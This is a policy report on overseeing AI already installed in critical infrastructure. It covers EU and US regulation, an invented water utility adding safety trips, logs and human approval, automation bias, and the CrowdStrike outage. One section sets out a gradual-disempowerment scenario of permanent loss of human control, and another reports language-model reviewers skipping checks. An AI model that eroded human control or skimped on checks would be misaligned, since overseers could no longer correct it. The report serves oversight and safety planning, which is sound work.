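Seven months is quick compared with most of the retrofits described earlier, but this case was favourable because the Pentagon could give orders to its own staff and rival companies were ready to take over the work. Michael said that some users preferred OpenAI's newer models to Claude and that xAI's were faster. The department therefore showed that it could change suppliers, but not that it could do without language models. A water utility whose vendor had built a model into a controller might have no rival product to switch to.

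The removal is also a poor guide to how quickly a government would act on a dangerous fault, because there was no fault. Michael concluded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, a lesson that applies whatever the reason for a removal.

### Careful operators, loosely defined technology

AI in infrastructure falls into two categories of Parson's typology of risks. Power grids are among his better-managed cases, largely because of the organisations that run them, but he lists AI among the loosely defined technologies. He also expects more trouble from technologies with many uses.

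A model that forecasts demand for a grid operator probably belongs in the same category as the grid, because it does one task and the operator can compare each forecast with actual demand. An agent that answers emails, writes code and issues work orders at the same company is much closer to the AI on Parson's list.

Even a careful operator may find AI harder to manage than older equipment. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson explains that operators of complex systems understand them least just after a major innovation, and learn more as they gain experience with a stable design. An electrical transformer can stay the same for 40 years. If a supplier replaces its language model every few months, some of what an operator has learned about the old version no longer applies. Keeping one version for longer would help, if the supplier still supports it.

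Operators also vary more in quality than his examples suggest. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny, and a town with two plant operators can't test a model the way a nuclear company would.

### How long can safeguards wait?

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure needs AI safeguards now, because they expect that changes in the models and their spread through critical systems will later make it difficult and extremely costly to reverse course. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

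The precedent supports their point about cost more than their point about urgency, since utilities have kept adding protection for decades. Acting early also has a drawback, because nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards will be useful.

Suppose a utility can fit a manual override for $1 million when it installs an AI system, or for $5 million later. If the early version is sure to work, fitting it now is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 20%. If the early version has a 50% chance of proving unsuitable, leaving the utility to pay the $5 million anyway, the threshold rises to 40%. These figures leave out any harm done while the utility waits, which could easily outweigh the difference in cost. The calculation favours starting with safeguards that are useful whatever goes wrong, such as logs and manual controls.

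Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change than Pendleton and colleagues do, but some of their advice is similar. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that governments should invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Otherwise, it argues, they will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures, such as trying to stop AI from spreading. The follow-up calls that approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

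### Could people lose control gradually?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a more pessimistic argument. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over more of that work, institutions will need people less, and people will have less power to change them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over the future, even without a hostile AI or sudden breakthrough.

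A utility with 200 engineers who understand its network has many people who can object to a bad plan. If it keeps only ten, who mostly approve what a model proposes, the power may stay on and each round of job cuts may look reasonable. But once nobody at the company can work out an alternative plan, the company can do little with its right to overrule the model.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, correcting the model would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps a similar scenario, concludes that much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met.

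*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. An accident, a shortage of money or a political backlash could interrupt it. Slow change would also leave time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades.

Extra time helps only if people notice the problem and still have the means to act. Lead pollution from petrol also built up over decades, and governments mostly allowed it. Problems are easier to notice and correct in infrastructure than in culture or politics, because a blackout is hard to miss and utilities already answer to regulators. Lost expertise is less visible, since it may not matter until the model fails. A regulator could look for it by testing each year whether a plant's staff take longer to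 restore service by hand.

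## What powers do governments have over AI that is already installed?

A regulator needs legal authority over a plant before it can order tests of the staff's manual skills. Governments can regulate the company that develops a model, the product that contains it, the operator that uses it, or a supplier that many operators share. Laws that regulate operators usually cover all the equipment those operators use, old or new. Product laws usually cover only products sold after a certain date, so they miss much of the AI already installed.

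### The EU's rules for new systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI as a product. Its strictest duties apply to uses it calls high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act covers companies that sell AI in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

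The supplier of a high-risk system must assess its risks, document how it works, build in logging and ensure that a person can oversee and stop it. The operator must assign competent people to that oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. If the system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days. Suppliers must also register these systems with national authorities, which would give regulators a partial list of where to look.

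None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments postpone the duties for infrastructure to 2 December 2027. AI safety components in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, generally have until 2 August 2028.

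The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of the amendments, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. According to the text, keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Some other duties took effect on time, including the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026 according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. These rules generally require suppliers to design customer-service chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI.

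The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. A system now has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for automation, convenience or better performance don't count as having a safety function. The lawmakers worried that the old wording would cover harmless tools.

In a waterworks, it may be hard to tell which models have a safety function. A model that shuts a pump when the pressure becomes dangerous clearly does, but one that sets pump speeds to save electricity probably doesn't, even though a bad setting could burst a pipe. Under the new explanation, classification depends on the supplier's purpose, whereas the original definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people. Suppliers now have a reason to describe their products as optimisation software, and regulators will have to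 check whether the description is accurate.

Other duties may move out of the AI Act. Industrial machinery will get its own AI requirements, which should apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the European Commission can limit duties that overlap with equally protective product laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. This spares manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but an operator may have to consult several laws to find out which rules its equipment should meet.

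### Why older systems are mostly exempt

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. The original *Article 111* put the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The amendments describe the exempt systems as those on the market before the relevant duties apply, so the cut-off for infrastructure appears to have moved to 2 December 2027 along with those duties. If so, the delay gives suppliers more time to comply and also exempts another 16 months of new products.

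The exemption applies to a system's design. According to the European Parliament and Council, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. If a company sells one AI chlorine controller in November 2027 and 500 identical ones in 2030, all 501 are exempt. A competitor that introduces a similar controller in January 2028 has to comply from the first sale, which makes the older design cheaper to offer.

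Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended deadlines for AI that is already on the market:

- Suppliers of general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks, have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line.
- Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.
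- Other high-risk systems have no deadline unless their design changes significantly.

A city-run waterworks might count as a public authority and so have to comply by 2030, while a private company using the same controller would not count as one and might never have to comply.

Much depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's introduction equates it with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the supplier didn't plan for in its first formal assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so it's unclear what its later changes should be compared with. Monthly retraining on new sensor data could therefore count as routine maintenance or as a series of new designs.

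This uncertainty probably matters more for a predictive model inside a controller, which might run unchanged for 15 years, than for a language model. Suppliers replace language models often enough that few will stay exempt for long.

Grandfathering can also discourage improvements. If adding a manual override counts as a significant change, the supplier must bring the whole system up to the new standard, so it may prefer to leave the override out. Environmental regulators have had this problem with old factories and power stations. In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the economist Robert Stavins concluded that stricter rules for new plants tend to keep old ones running longer, and can even increase pollution. The exemption still has a reasonable purpose, because redesigning every installed controller by a fixed deadline would be expensive and could itself cause failures.

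Some EU law does apply to older AI. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, requires most large and medium-sized operators in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers. It makes no exception for old equipment, and national authorities can inspect the most important operators and give them binding instructions. But the directive concerns the security of systems and data, so it probably doesn't cover a model that stays online and is never hacked but recommends the wrong chlorine dose.

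### Suppliers that many banks share

Banking regulators have gone further than most in dealing with shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services and to have an exit plan for any service that supports a critical function. These duties cover existing contracts as well as new ones.

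If a bank relied on a model as heavily as the Pentagon relied on Claude, DORA would therefore require the bank to plan in advance how to stop using the model. The registers also let supervisors see which suppliers many firms share. They give a less complete picture of AI use, because a contract for ordinary software can be listed without any sign that the software contains a language model.

European supervisors can designate the most important suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, published on 18 November 2025, names 19 companies. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none of the specialist AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also leaves out Cloudflare, whose network failed the same day.

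Supervisors can demand documents from a designated supplier and inspect its premises. If it refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

They have less power to make the supplier fix anything, because they can only recommend changes. The supplier then has 60 days to either say it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of the service, but that threat is weak if the banks have no other supplier to switch to.

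Britain's critical third parties regime gives financial regulators more power, but only over companies that the Treasury has designated. Under rules in force since January 2025, regulators can set standards for a designated supplier, order it to act and ultimately stop it from serving financial firms. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not having designated any company.

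Both regimes protect finance. A water company that uses the same cloud provider as a bank may benefit from any repairs, but the financial supervisors don't check whether the water company's pumps would keep running without the cloud.

### Guidance and duties in the United States

Most American federal guidance written specifically for AI in infrastructure is voluntary, including the advice from CISA and its partners and the NIST concept note by Sheh and Stanley. The note announces a profile, a guide that will apply NIST's general framework for AI risk to infrastructure and suggest practices for operators "to consider". The profile will cover older systems and equipment spread over long distances, which many AI rules neglect. It should also help utilities tell vendors precisely what they need, for example that a model must fail safely. As of its last update on 7 April 2026, NIST's web page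 *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* offers the concept note and a mailing list but no draft of the profile.

Voluntary guidance can become binding if a utility writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a similar standard. This requirement is a small exception in a law that mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing, and a policy is easier to produce than a working safeguard.

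Other binding duties come from laws that don't mention AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) explains that any software with access to the important computer systems of the high-voltage grid has to meet NERC's mandatory security standards. The owner has to control who can use the software, assess its vulnerabilities and manage every change, however long it has been running. A utility may find this hard if its supplier updates a model every week, so the standards could slow the adoption of such AI in control rooms.

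According to the same article, it's unsettled whether a company faces the same penalties when an AI decision breaks a reliability rule as when a person's decision does. Regulators would have a strong reason to treat them alike, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by taking people out of the decision.

Federal regulators can also act on some products after their sale, as in Tesla's recall of two million cars. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, including one that uses AI. Since 2022, the law has also let the agency approve a manufacturer's planned updates in advance, so the company doesn't need new permission for each one. A similar arrangement could reduce the EU's difficulty with retrained models. But some software that only advises doctors falls outside the agency's authority, even if doctors rarely overrule it.

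### Utility regulators

State commissions oversee most private electricity, gas and water companies in the United States. According to Mondaq, none had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026. Only Arizona's commission had opened a formal inquiry, asking electric, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered its utilities to report on their AI twice a year. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, the commission wants to know what the utilities use AI for and what type they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. It will use the answers to decide what further rules it needs. Dennis DiBari, an official at the state's Department of Public Service, called a possible failure or misconfiguration of AI "a new risk category". *New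 York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes the order as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities.

The first reports were due within 60 days, or by about 16 November. National Grid said it would provide the inventory. No news coverage of the reports' contents seems to have appeared yet, so it's too early to say whether the companies gave useful detail or just a list of product names.

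The order only requires information, but the commission could go further. Hodgson Russ' *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps* explains that the commission based its proposed cybersecurity rules on utilities' long-standing duty to provide safe and adequate service, and on its own power to order reasonable improvements. Both apply to equipment already in use, so they would probably also support an order to add logs or manual controls to an installed model. The commission also sets private utilities' rates, so it can decide how much of the cost customers pay.

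These powers are much older than AI. New York law, as published by the State Senate, still lets the state's Public Service Commission require companies that supply manufactured gas to add natural gas to it. The duty to provide adequate service still applies although the technology it was written for has been replaced, but companies have little warning of what the commission might order next.

New York's order also has gaps. The commission doesn't regulate New York City's water supply, which a city department runs, so its inventory of private utilities leaves out a system that serves more than eight million people. The six months between reports is long enough for a vendor to replace the model in its product twice, and the utility might not know that the product contains a model.

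Connecticut's petition asks about outside vendors in an attempt to close the last of these gaps. According to WSHU, it also seeks details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and any use in meters or power-plant maintenance. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that the petition cites statements by two utility companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI. The petition is still only a request, but utilities would have to answer if the state's regulator agreed to open the review.

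### Why laws on AI developers leave regulators guessing

A law on developers can reach models already in use by regulating only a few companies. The EU's August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models is one example. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state. Officials can learn from these documents how a company tests its model, but not whether a particular waterworks uses it.

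The developer of an AI model may not know which utilities use it. The developer might sell access to a cloud company, which resells it to a software vendor, which builds the model into a program for predicting power cuts. The developer would see requests from the cloud company or the vendor, but only the vendor would know which utilities bought the program. If the vendor had instead downloaded a freely available model, the developer might have no record of its use.

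These laws also don't cover most of the AI closest to the equipment. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed to train a neural network by multiplying the number of adjustable values by the number of training examples, and then by six. A utility's model with a million adjustable values, trained on a billion sensor readings, would need about 6 × 10^15 calculations, and the legal threshold is about 17 billion times higher.

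Not knowing where AI is installed makes the stronger powers risky to use. When a developer builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the amended EU Act gives the Commission's AI Office wide powers to supervise the developer, including the power to order the system off the market. Such an order could be the right response to a dangerous fault, but it would affect every customer at once, much like a common-cause failure, and some might have no fallback. If officials had inventories from operators, they could at least warn the operators first and stagger the withdrawal.

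### Should the rules be binding?

The first argument against binding rules is their cost. The European Parliament and Council concede that complying with the AI Act has been more burdensome than expected, partly because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Fixed costs are hardest on small operators. A report that takes a week to write is a minor expense for National Grid but a serious one for a town with two plant operators.

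Rules can also delay technology that would make infrastructure safer. Suppose an AI tool would prevent four power cuts a year, and a compulsory review delays it by six months, which allows two power cuts. If there is a 5% chance that the tool has a hidden flaw that would cause 60 power cuts, and the review would catch it, the review prevents three on average, more than the delay allows. At a 3% chance, it prevents only 1.8, so the delay does more harm than good. Nobody knows the true probability for a new tool, so people can reasonably disagree about such reviews.

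This objection is weaker for AI that is already installed, because an inspector can review it while it keeps running. Operators lose its benefits only if they have to switch it off.

The third objection is that AI rules age quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add provisions for general-purpose models before adopting it. Lawmakers have now changed the definition of a safety component before the duties that depend on it have started. Rules about results, such as New York's duty to provide safe service, last longer, but companies can't be sure in advance what will satisfy them.

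An operator doesn't bear the full cost of its failures. Suppose a utility has a 10% chance each year of a power cut that would cost its customers $50 million and itself $2 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for $1 million a year would prevent an average of $5.2 million in losses a year, but only $200,000 of that would be the utility's, so the utility has no financial reason to follow voluntary advice to install it. Owners of American solar farms had non-binding recommendations for years, and the same kind of fault kept recurring.

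Binding rules also give regulators information that companies have little reason to volunteer. A duty to report what is installed costs much less than a redesign, doesn't depend on one type of model and can cover old systems as easily as new ones. The case for it seems strong even if the objections to stricter rules are valid. The case for detailed technical requirements is less certain, and the EU's delay shows how hard they are to prepare.

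### How the powers compare

| Law or action | Whom or what it reaches | Does it cover AI already in use? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Product and its operator | Mostly no, unless the design changes or it is for a public authority | Old designs can stay on sale |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Yes, by August 2027 | Doesn't show where operators use the models |
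| EU NIS2 Directive | Operator | Yes | Covers security more than bad recommendations |
| EU DORA | Financial firms and their shared suppliers | Yes | Can't directly order a supplier to make repairs |
| UK critical third parties regime | Shared suppliers to finance | Yes, once the Treasury designates the supplier | No designations in the first year |
| NIST profile | Operator | Yes, as advice | Voluntary and still in preparation |
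| NERC security standards | Grid companies | Yes | Written for computer security in general |
| Montana's 2025 law | Operator | Apparently | Requires a policy, not a particular safeguard |
| New York's order | Private utilities | Yes | Requires reports only |
| Connecticut's petition | Utilities | Only if the regulator agrees | Not yet a duty |
| California's developer law | Developer | Partly, through incident reports | Misses small predictive models |

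## What would it take to add oversight to a system that cannot be switched off?

If a regulator orders a water utility to add logs or manual controls to its AI, engineers have to do the work while the utility keeps supplying water. Eastmoor Water, an invented example, supplies 60,000 people from three treatment plants, and its tanks hold about 12 hours' supply. Two years ago it bought one AI model to run its pumps when electricity is cheap and another to set the chlorine dose. Staff used to do both jobs by hand, and several of them have since retired.

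Eastmoor can't shut down its plants while it adds oversight, and it isn't sure its remaining staff could run them well without the models. It therefore has to do this in stages, starting with steps that don't touch the running equipment. Most of the steps come from the December 2025 guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC, which gives no costs.

### Listing the AI and what relies on it

Under the guidance, operators should list their AI components and anything that relies on them. Eastmoor's purchase records show two models, but suppliers and staff identify three more AI components when asked. The pump vendor gets its water demand forecast from another company. A batch of new flow meters has built-in anomaly detection. The office software includes a language model, which the night shift has started using to summarise alarms and draft work orders.

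For each AI system, Eastmoor records the supplier, the version, where it runs, what data it reads, what it can change and who can turn it off. Only the suppliers know some of this. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate contracts that make suppliers explain their AI features, and to ask suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. They also suggest agreeing on when the operator can disable a feature. Eastmoor has already signed its contracts, so it may have to wait until renewal to insist on these terms, although a legal duty to report its AI would give it a reason to press its suppliers sooner.

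An engineer then takes each AI output and asks what would happen if it stopped, and what would happen if it were wrong. This takes interviews as well as diagrams, because official maps leave links out. The finance department, for example, turns out to buy electricity a day ahead using the pump schedule. Two other links are more worrying:

- Both models use the same demand forecast, so one bad forecast can upset pumping and dosing on the same day.
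- At each plant, a single chlorine analyser supplies both the dosing model and the high-chlorine alarm. If the analyser reads too low, the model adds more chlorine and the alarm stays silent.

### Limits outside the model

Because the analyser is shared, Eastmoor has little protection against an overdose. Chemical plants have dealt with this kind of problem for decades. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes a plant's everyday control system from its safety instrumented system, which uses sensors and logic to detect a dangerous condition and devices such as valves to bring the plant to a safe state. The international standard IEC 61511 is the benchmark for managing these safety systems in the process industries.

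The approach suits AI because nobody has to understand why the dosing model failed. The safety system only has to detect when water contains too much chlorine and stop it from reaching customers.

Eastmoor could start by programming the dosing controller to refuse any dose outside a fixed range. This is cheap and worth doing, but the limit would run on the same controller as the model and rely on the same analyser. The standard's first edition, IEC (2003), says an ordinary control system can't count as reducing a risk by a factor of ten or more unless it meets the standard itself. It also doesn't let designers assume that such a system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. A vendor's claim that its model has never failed is therefore no reason to leave out the safety system. (The second edition is IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), and a real utility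 should work from that.)

Eastmoor also needs an independent protection layer, a safeguard that shares no parts with the main controller and so still works if the controller fails. At each plant this would be a second analyser with its own simple logic, able to stop, or "trip", the dosing pump without going through the model.

Suppose dosing goes dangerously wrong once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. Each occasion is a "demand" on the safety trip. If the trip fails on one demand in 100, the expected number of accidents is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005 a year.

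That assumes the trip's failures have nothing to do with the cause of the demand. Suppose instead that in 5% of demands the cause also disables the trip, perhaps because a technician has miscalibrated both analysers. The trip then fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest, so the expected number of accidents is 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.03 a year, six times as many as before.

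| Safeguard | Accidents a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Fails 1 time in 10 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Fails 1 time in 100 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Fails 1 time in 100, and 5% of demands disable it | 0.030 | 34 years |
| Fails 1 time in 1,000, and 5% of demands disable it | 0.025 | 39 years |
| Fails 1 time in 100, and 1% of demands disable it | 0.010 | 100 years |

Buying a trip system that is ten times more reliable would hardly reduce accidents, because nearly all the remaining ones come from the shared cause. Eastmoor would reduce them much more by buying the second analyser from a different manufacturer and having a different technician calibrate it.

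The 5% is only an illustration, but some evidence suggests that engineers underestimate shared causes. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. It suggests assuming that 11% to 20% of component failures have a shared cause, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in a 2013 handbook. The results varied a lot between installations.

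Those figures are shares of component failures, not of demands, so they can't replace the 5% in the calculation. They can be used to estimate how often both analysers would fail if Eastmoor fitted two identical ones in the trip and relied on at least one working. If each fails one time in 100 independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If 15% of failures affect both, the suggested figure for process instruments, both fail about one time in 640.

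### Choosing a safe state

Engineers also have to decide what the trip should do. Stopping the chlorine prevents an overdose and keeping the water flowing prevents dry taps, but doing both sends undisinfected water into the town. IEC requires designers to look for individually safe states that become dangerous when combined. Eastmoor's trip therefore has to stop the dosing pump and close the plant's outlet valve. The tanks and the other two plants then supply the town while staff find the fault.

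Under the standard, the plant normally has to stay in the safe state until someone resets it, so the model can't start dosing again on its own. The plant must also have a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that doesn't depend on the trip's logic.

The trip wouldn't catch everything. A separate low-chlorine limit would catch a large shortfall, but the model might dose slightly too little chlorine for weeks without crossing a limit. Pumping needs its own limits on pressure and tank level.

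### Keeping a record

Eastmoor should log what the models receive and what they do, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend. The log should identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary machine. Otherwise an investigator might see that "control room" raised the dose at 3 a.m. and not know whether a person or the model did. Eastmoor also records the model's version and every time an operator overrides it.

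The data would be easy to store. If 200 sensors each send a 20-byte reading every ten seconds, a year of readings takes up about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Getting the data may be harder, because the pump model runs on the vendor's computers and the vendor may not want to share its inputs.

Someone also has to read the logs. An engineer could compare each week's doses with the range that staff consider normal and look into any steady drift. The guidance recommends deciding in advance how poor an AI system's results must get before the plant goes back to ordinary control. Without such a threshold, staff have to debate whether to switch while the problem gets worse.

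### Reducing the model's authority

Eastmoor may need months to order and fit its trips. Until then, it can reduce the harm from a wrong dose by giving the dosing model less authority. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways to divide authority between people and AI in infrastructure.

| Mode | What people do | Where the paper would use it | At Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|---|
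| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Millisecond load balancing on a power grid | No AI system |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Pump schedules |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Decisions where an error could do great harm | Chlorine dosing, until the trips are working |
| Human in command | Set the goals and limits | Crises and unexpected events | Managers during a flood or contamination |

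The last column applies the paper somewhat beyond its water examples, which are robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams. But the paper recommends keeping a human in the loop where a decision to intervene affects safety or continuity of service, and chlorine dosing affects both.

Sharma and Pursiainen stress the difference between having an operator on the loop and having one in the loop. The AI carries on if an operator on the loop gets distracted, but an operator in the loop has to respond before it acts. Waiting for that response is safer for a change of dose, but it would be useless for a fault that people are too slow to stop.

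Approving every change isn't practical either. If the model adjusts the dose every five minutes, three plants produce 864 requests a day, too many for operators to consider each one carefully. Eastmoor could instead have an operator approve a narrow range for each plant at the start of each eight-hour shift, which takes nine approvals a day. The model can adjust the dose within that range but needs approval to go outside it. Once the trips are working, dosing can move to the second mode.

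The language model needs a stricter rule because CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting such models make safety decisions. It can still draft a work order for a broken pump, but operators shouldn't use it to decide whether a chlorine alarm is genuine. They should read the alarm list itself, since the model's summary might leave out an important alarm. Eastmoor also checks that the assistant's account can't change plant settings.

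### Will the operator notice?

Approval protects customers only if operators sometimes refuse it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But people who rarely control a plant get out of practice, and it's hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. She suggested that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

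Later research supports part of her worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information. People miss problems that a system doesn't flag, and they act on its bad advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people cross-checked less and followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves. It also cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

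False alarms make the operator's job harder. Suppose one recommended dose in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 recommendations, it raises about 100 false alarms and one real one. About 99% of the alarms are false, so an operator will probably dismiss the real one too.

For these reasons, safety engineers don't rely heavily on operators. HSE says they typically assume that an operator, even in a well-designed system, fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in 100 at best. At one in ten, relying on an operator to answer a chlorine alarm would allow ten times as many accidents as relying on the trip. The alarm would also need its own analyser, or it might not sound.

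An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests that reviewers may miss errors more because they don't look things up than because they can't recognise a mistake. Reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained errors. When they knew the true rate, all 40 reviews looked something up and no wrong figure got through. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews looked nothing up, and 22.5% of the documents went out with a wrong figure. Every review that looked up a relevant line corrected the error. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about people, but it is a warning to anyone who plans to have one model check another.

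Eastmoor can make the operators' job easier. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they had to decide before seeing its answer. The AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, though they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Operators could therefore write down their own chlorine range at the start of a shift, then compare it with the model's. This would also give them practice.

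*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of public services, points out that it matters which outputs reach the operators. If Eastmoor's staff see only doses outside the approved range, they will never catch a bad dose within it. Also showing them a few randomly chosen doses from within the range each week would help. The study didn't test how well reviewers perform, though, and its experiment covered only one task and one model.

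According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the EU's AI Act requires overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on a system automatically. Awareness seems unlikely to be enough for a tired operator on a night shift. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. It is therefore unclear how far that research applies to control rooms. Eastmoor should measure how often its own operators catch errors, ideally in a simulator where it can plant some.

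### How a protective tool crashed 8.5 million computers

Trips, logs and monitors are also software, or depend on it, so they can fail too. The largest recent example came from CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security product that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows machines, part of Falcon runs deep inside the operating system and starts early so that it can catch malicious programs that launch before the user's own.

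Falcon compares activity on the computer with patterns in files that CrowdStrike sends out. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a type of pattern introduced in February 2024 called for 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new file required a particular value for that input. The software tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

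Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests used the same accept-anything setting. The new pattern type passed a stress test in March, and four earlier patterns worked normally in use. The program that checks each file before release was also designed for 21 inputs, because that was the number in the definition. It therefore shared an error with what it was checking, much as Eastmoor's alarm did with its dosing model.

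CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected about 8.5 million machines in that time. This was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

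Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned American hospital networks from the internet and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 related directly to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. The scans can't show whether staff found a way around a problem, and the study didn't measure harm to patients.

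CrowdStrike describes the pattern files as separate from Falcon's AI models, and the outage would have happened without any AI in the product. The outage is still a good warning for Eastmoor, because organisations installed Falcon to make themselves safer and it became a source of common-cause failure.

### Changing one plant at a time

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the pattern files, which went out to everyone at once. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files, given customers control over when they receive them and added the missing checks.

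Delaying a security update gives attackers more time to use a new technique. Eastmoor has much less reason to hurry, because a slightly better pump schedule can wait a month.

The utility should therefore test each change away from the live plants first, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend. Cheap, simplified tests come first, followed by tests with real controllers that aren't running anything. The new version of the dosing model can then run at one plant without controlling it, so engineers can compare its doses with the current model's. It takes control there only after that comparison, while the other two plants keep the old version.

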